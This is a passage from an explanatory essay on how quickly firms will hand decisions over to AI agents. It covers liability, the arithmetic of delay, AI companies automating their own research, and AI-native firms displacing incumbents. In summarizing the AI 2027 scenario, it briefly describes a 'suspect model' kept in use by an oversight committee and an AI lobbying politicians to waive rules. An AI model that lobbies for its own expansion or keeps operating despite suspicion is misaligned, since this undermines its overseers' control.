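Liability slows firms for a different reason. Xu and colleagues define delegated work as work for which the agent is accountable, meaning that someone checks the result against the request. But an agent cannot legally pay damages or lose a licence, so a firm or a person has to answer for what it does, and will want time to understand it first. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies that fear they might be liable are "just stopping the activity". How cautious a firm should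 be depends on whether it can undo a mistake. Sumner could repair 19 faults in his program after he found them. An insurer can later pay a claim that it wrongly refused, but that does not undo the harm to a customer who has spent the winter with a leaking roof.

### How much delay would remain

As an invented example, suppose a change takes 40 years, with 25 spent on work that agents could do ten times faster and 15 on waiting that nobody can shorten. Agents would cut the 25 years to 2.5, for a total of 17.5. Even infinitely fast agents would not shorten the 15 years of waiting, so the dispute is about how much of the delay is fixed. If only 5 of the 40 years were fixed, the total would fall to 8.5.

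This sum assumes that the causes of delay come one after another. In practice they overlap, and the overlap can matter more than the agents' speed.

| How the delays fit together | Years before agents | Years with agents ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years of redesign, followed by a 15-year wait | 40 | 17.5 |
| 40 years of redesign, with a 15-year wait during it | 40 | 15 |
| A 40-year wait, with 25 years of redesign during it | 40 | 40 |

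Before the 1920s, the electric motor's history looked somewhat like the last row. Engineers were working out better layouts while the old factories wore out, so faster engineering alone would have saved little time. AI agents might save more because they can shorten both the redesign and the wait for old systems to be replaced, by making it cheap to replace software that still works.

The total also depends on whether trials can run at the same time. Suppose the 40 years consist of ten rounds, each with 2.5 years of design and 1.5 years of trial. If design becomes ten times faster, a round takes 1.75 years and the total is again 17.5 years. But if designs take little work to produce, a large firm could try all ten at once in different offices and finish in 1.75 years. This works only if no design depends on what the firm learned from an earlier one. For example, a firm could test ten ways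 of sorting claims side by side, but it could not set staffing levels for the best one until it knew which one was best.

The 40 years also refer to a whole economy, and much of a delay that long may come from firms starting at different times, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study of computers suggested. Agents shorten that part of the delay only if they lead owners to start sooner. Sumner's experience suggests that they can do this by making a change cheap enough to be worth trying, which may matter more than the speed of the work once it begins. But most executives surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 expected no gain from AI, and owners who share that view may not begin even a quick reorganization.

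### Recursive technology and recursive adoption

The best-known short statement of the slow view in 2026 is Frank Flight's "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." Flight wrote it for Citadel Securities that February, in reply to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah written as a fictional memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has displaced so many office workers that American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Flight argued that people were confusing a technology that can improve itself with an economy that adopts it at the same accelerating rate.

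His main reason is that technologies spread along an S-curve, in which adoption levels off once it reaches users who gain less. He adds that integrating a technology is costly, that regulation tends to follow, and that physical capital and energy limit firms' use of AI. He also cites St. Louis Fed survey data in which the share of people using generative AI for work every day had stayed roughly stable.

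Flight is right that capability and adoption are separate, but a technology following an S-curve can take three years or sixty to reach every firm. The survey data predate most of the growth in agents in the first half of 2026. But Codex's usage figures for June support him more than its growth rate does. Only 17.3 per cent of business users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks, and fewer than 1 per cent of individual users had.

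The slogan is weakest where agents do part of the work of adoption. Claude rewrote Bun, the software that Claude Code runs on, and the result reached users within weeks. On a smaller scale, each saved skill makes the agent easier for the next employee to use. In these cases better AI does speed up adoption, until the next step needs a person to consent or a customer to respond. Most of the limits Flight lists are steps of this kind.

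Patel answers the slow view with a comparison from the writer Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy almost immediately, so an AI with the same abilities would too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a firm must reorganize before it can use any new kind of worker. It is less convincing about handing decisions to AI, because a firm can sue, dismiss or promote an immigrant, and other people know how to deal with one. The comparison also applies only to an AI that learns on the job as people do, which Patel did not think existed when he cited it.

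Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a middle position when Patel put the argument to him. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* paraphrases him as saying that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, and that AI still takes a lot of work to sell. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and he expected that growth to start slowing during 2026. Amodei has an incentive to tell investors that customers will adopt AI at once, so his concession carries some weight.

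Griffin told an audience at Stanford that agents at Citadel, the investment company he runs, do in hours or days what employees with doctorates used to do in weeks or months, according to Morgan in *Tale of two halves*. This is compatible with his trading firm's argument, because a rich firm full of programmers can put agents to work quickly on research that it checks itself, while most firms in the economy take much longer.

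The most direct reply to Flight builds on that difference between firms. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, accepts that old institutions will be slow to change, but asks whether they would survive if the firms that use AI well became much more productive than the rest. Surveys might still find that only a small share of workers rely heavily on AI, even as the firms employing those workers take over the market.

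## Automated laboratories and new firms built around AI

The handover to AI need not wait for incumbents to reorganize if other firms can bring it about without them, which could happen in two ways. In the lab-automation scenario, AI takes over research inside an AI company and produces far more capable systems, which then change the rest of the economy. In the other forecast, AI-native firms take customers from incumbents until the incumbents shrink or close. Either could happen even if all four premises of the slow argument are true of existing firms.

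### From coding to factories in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own research. The scenario measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more capability out of the same computing power. In the scenario it normally accounts for about half of AI's improvement. The other half comes from adding computing power, which keeps growing at its usual speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI improve only about five times as fast overall.

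| Date in the scenario | What AI does at OpenBrain | Multiplier | Who outside has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps researchers with coding | 1.5 | Investors, and suppliers of chips and power |
| January 2027 | Works in teams, each managed by a researcher | 3 | People paid to record themselves doing long tasks |
| March 2027 | Does all the coding | 4 | No one new |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research | 10 | No one new |
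| September 2027 | Outperforms every human researcher | 50 | A government that could stop the work and does not |
| 2028 | Advises officials and plans factories | Not given | Regulators, legislators, factory owners and workers |

In the AI 2027 scenario, adding agents speeds up algorithmic progress much less than one might expect. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its agent, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. Research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, takes longer to train than coding. By September the agents have that too, but OpenBrain lacks the computing power to run experiments fast enough to keep up with them.

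Until then, hardly anyone outside OpenBrain has to reorganize. The company needs chips, electricity and money, but its suppliers and investors already know how to provide them. In the scenario, progress slows where an outside organization has to change how it works. The Department of Defense starts buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and purchasing rules delay its use of the technology. By 2028 OpenBrain has AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task, but new medicines still move through the American drug regulator at "excruciatingly slow" speed, though faster than ever before.

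Factories multiply quickly in the scenario because governments let them bypass such organizations. In the ending where an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using a suspect model, America and China set up special economic zones with red tape waived. An AI plans the factories and instructs the workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones let a country avoid its old organizations, much as a greenfield site let MacroMed, a medical products maker, use its new machines without its old habits.

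The fast change outside the laboratory therefore depends on politicians waiving rules that they have kept for decades. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain this by an arms race with China and by the AI's lobbying. They think the story would hold even if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Ordinary lobbyists seldom win exemptions on such a scale, so the arms race has to explain most of the waivers. Their precedent is the Second World War, when governments had car factories make planes and tanks. It is good evidence that firms can reorganize quickly when the state gives the orders and buys the output, but weak evidence that they would do so in peacetime.

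The dates in AI 2027 are less firm than its title suggests. It gives 2027 as the most likely single year for AI that matches people at most work, but the median dates behind it were later. Lifland's median for the March 2027 milestone, an AI that can do all the coding, was 2030 at publication, and a revision in July 2025 moved the forecast's median a year and a half later. AI 2027 also says the progress it describes during 2027 could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

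In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the AI 2027 scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true, so getting the month of an event wrong is only weak evidence against it. It would be much stronger evidence if AI companies automated nearly all their coding and their research hardly sped up.

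### Why an AI company can change quickly

An AI company has fewer causes of delay than almost any other firm. It builds the agents, its own staff use them, and its managers decide who approves what. Most of its work is software, so a programmer can learn in minutes whether a change runs, while an insurer may need months to learn whether a new claims process drives customers away. An AI company can train its next model on its own work, whereas Patel doubted that anyone would pay to train a separate model on each employer's habits. The company can also let staff use as much AI as they like, as OpenAI did when its lawyers and recruiters moved most of their AI work to Codex in a few months.

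Even so, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Under this rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took.

Anthropic could remove this bottleneck more easily than an insurer could remove its own, because it can let agents review code without asking a regulator or persuading a customer. Its programming would then move from the review stage to the exceptions stage. An AI company's control over its own workflow lets it both reorganize and hand over decisions quickly.

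### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher share, so the number evidently depends on what one counts. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures research progress, because an agent may write fifty lines where a person would have written ten, and a person may still have chosen the task and checked the result.

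Most evidence on productivity comes from self-reports. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several such estimates. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In an earlier METR study, experienced programmers were less productive with early-2025 AI than without it.

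The same review criticizes Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research accelerates substantially before AI does all of it. This matters for the argument that firms will hand over to AI slowly, because a firm can pull far ahead of others even while its people still make the important choices.

In an Anthropic test of decisions about AI research, the company's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. The newest models generally beat people on optimization problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but they usually fail at complex debugging. The success rate on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published study from its code and data, rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later.

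OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth suggests that the company finds the agents useful, though the share may still be small. OpenAI also said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention this.

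### Research that agents could not finish

Most tests of AI research give the agent a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents do without one. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each run lasted six days, with 3,000 dollars for the model and further credit for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agents' paper as a conference reviewer would.

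The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' judgement was the problem. They started with sensible ideas, close to the original authors' own, but tested them on small or hand-made datasets and gave up too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each began with its most ambitious idea, so that was also the first it dropped. AI reviewers found many of the faults human reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither agent started again with a better design, though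 each had more than half its model budget left.

The study's sample of two papers is small. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they also had their own answers to the same questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, the leading defenders of the slow view, are authors of the study, although their co-authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the team published the reviews. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent failed in nearly all the same ways. The team plans to test some of the newer models released since.

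It is less clear how much these failures matter for lab automation. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the progress at AI companies comes from open-ended research and how much from raising scores that a computer can check. If it comes mostly from raising scores, agents could speed up AI progress a lot while still writing bad papers. The agents' failures may also be temporary. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. Two rejected papers are not enough to show that AI reviewers can do this, since a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times.

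### Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research could make AI progress keep accelerating by itself, with no more human researchers and no more computing power. In their simplest calibrated model, this happens if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

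Each of the three factors is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing power.

They estimate the return to research from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. To measure how capability responds to efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. A roughly 2.7-fold increase in a model's training compute has gone with a score 6.5 points higher, and they assume that an equal increase in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. So the acceleration sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

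There is almost no data on the remaining factor, the response of research effort to capability. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the survey of Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If engineers have since become four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold.

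At 9 per cent, the three factors still multiply to about 0.56. On the model's assumptions, each point of progress from other sources would eventually lead to another 0.56 of a point, then 0.32 and so on, for about 2.3 points in all. AI would speed up its own development considerably, but progress would still depend on adding people and computing power.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research requires more than engineers' labour. But 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the effect seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the latest eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is not happening now but could begin soon.

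An acceleration might also stop soon after it began. Suppose that training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one step, training would become twice as efficient, but it would improve no further until someone made the other step more efficient. Better algorithms may also be useful only on larger computers, in which case progress would have to wait for data centres to be built.

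The effect on ordinary firms depends mostly on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In a narrow acceleration, agents would get much better at software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but not at messier work such as judging which refusals an insurer's customers will accept. The acceleration could still broaden if, for example, agents found a way for models to keep learning while in use, which would remove the main weakness that Patel saw in December 2025. Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that self-improvement cannot remove limits outside the AI system.

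AI companies also depend on the slower economy around them. They buy chips mostly with investors' money, so they can expand ahead of their customers as long as investors expect demand to catch up. If firms adopt AI slowly, revenue will fall short of expectations, and the companies may have to buy less computing power. The lab-automation scenario therefore avoids the need for incumbents to reorganize only if it happens before investors lose patience. Local opposition can also slow AI companies down. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

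Forecasts of the loop's strength vary widely. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI's effective computing power would grow three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. The forecasters were answering different questions, and Clark had nine more months of evidence, but he works for a company that hopes to build such a system.

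### New firms in place of old ones

According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects a future in which people keep control of the direction of AI and companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Such firms would not have to wait for incumbents to learn, and because they would be new, they could more easily adopt complementary practices all at once.

New firms built around AI would also hand over decisions differently. At an incumbent, staff go from reviewing every decision to reviewing only exceptions when a manager removes an approval step. A new insurer may never have had that step. Its founders could let agents settle all small claims from the first day, so no one would have to give up control over them.

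*Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) found that virtually all labour productivity growth in American retail came from more productive new stores replacing less productive ones that closed. This strongly supports the idea that an industry can change while most of its workplaces do not. But many of the new stores belonged to large national chains, so the evidence is partly about big firms opening new sites, as MacroMed did, rather than start-ups outcompeting them.

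There is also evidence that poor performers can last a long time. The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour notes that very productive and far less productive firms coexist in the same industries. A large enough productivity gap might drive out the laggards, but existing gaps have not, so a modest advantage from AI probably won't either.

The best evidence that AI can create a large gap between firms comes from the trial in which start-ups that studied AI-native companies earned far more than the others. The trial compared start-ups only with each other, so it does not establish whether any of them took customers from incumbents.

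### How long new firms would need to win a market

The speed of displacement depends mainly on one number. Let *r* be new firms' sales divided by incumbents' sales. If the new firms have 1 per cent of the market, *r* is 1/99. They have half the market when *r* reaches 1, so *r* has to grow 99-fold. If it grows by a fraction *g* each year, this takes

ln 99 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

years. If *r* doubles every year, new firms reach half the market in about 6.6 years. If it grows by 25 per cent a year, they need about 20.6. The first is fast enough to refute a forecast of decades for that industry, and the second is about what the slow argument predicts.

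| Yearly growth of *r* | Years to half the market from 1% | Years to half the market from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.6 | 31.0 |
| 50% | 11.3 | 17.0 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 200% | 4.2 | 6.3 |

The time new firms take to reach half of a market also depends on their starting share. Firms that start with 0.1 per cent have to grow about ten times as much as those that start with 1 per cent, which adds more than ten years at a growth rate of 25 per cent a year.

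The fast and slow cases would be hard to tell apart at first. Two years after starting at 1 per cent, new firms would have 3.9 per cent of the market if *r* doubled yearly and 1.6 per cent if it grew by 25 per cent a year. Both shares are small enough for an incumbent to ignore. A survey that found few AI-native firms would therefore give little reason to expect a slow handover. The growth of their combined share over several years would be much better evidence of its pace.

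Doubling *r* every year is also hard. To raise it from 0.5 to 1, new firms must go from a third of the market to half, which in a market of constant size means taking a sixth of all sales in one year. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Anthropic's has grown faster. But these companies were mostly selling something new, and growing quickly is much easier in a new market than when taking customers from existing firms.

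### What could hold new firms back

Obstacles that slow growth add more time than obstacles that delay the start. If an insurer needs two years to get a licence, the fast case takes 8.6 years instead of 6.6. If customers' distrust cuts the growth of *r* from 100 to 50 per cent a year, the fast case takes 11.3 years.

Distrust could well have that effect in insurance, because a customer finds out whether an insurer pays only after something has gone wrong. In a year or two, a new firm can build a reputation for paying small claims, but not for paying out on life policies thirty years later. But customers who have waited four days for a payout on spoiled food may not care much whether a person or an AI approves it.

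New firms can sometimes avoid needing a licence by selling policies backed by a licensed insurer, or by handling claims for incumbents. In the second case, the incumbent could hand an entire department to AI by signing a contract, without redesigning anything, and the new firm's share of the insurance market would stay at zero. Capital requirements are harder to avoid, because an insurer has to hold reserves against the policies it sells. If its sales double every year, its reserves have to grow at a similar pace. Investors may supply the money, but before putting in much, they will want to see that the agents price risk well.

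The gain from using AI also depends on what share of costs it can reduce. Suppose an insurer spends 70 of every 100 dollars in premiums on claims and 10 on office work that agents could do. An AI-native rival that did the office work for nothing could cut its prices by at most 10 per cent. If its agents misjudged risks and its claims rose by a seventh, it would lose that advantage. An AI-native software company could undercut its rivals by much more, because salaries are most of a software company's costs, but a new steelmaker organized around AI would still have to pay for a steelworks.

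Incumbents can also respond by learning from the new firms or buying them. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records to trace AI specialists' moves among some 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. Firms became more productive when they hired AI specialists from companies that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly, but gained little from hiring them from other companies. AI-native firms often have both features, so incumbents may learn their methods by hiring their former staff. The data predate AI agents, and firms that hire such people may already have been improving, though the effect held in several checks for this.

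When an established firm buys an AI-native rival, the purchase can stop the handover to AI or complete it. An insurer that buys the rival to close it down keeps its old claims department. If the insurer instead moves its own customers onto the rival's systems, AI agents may soon decide most of its claims, but market-share statistics would show only that a start-up had disappeared.
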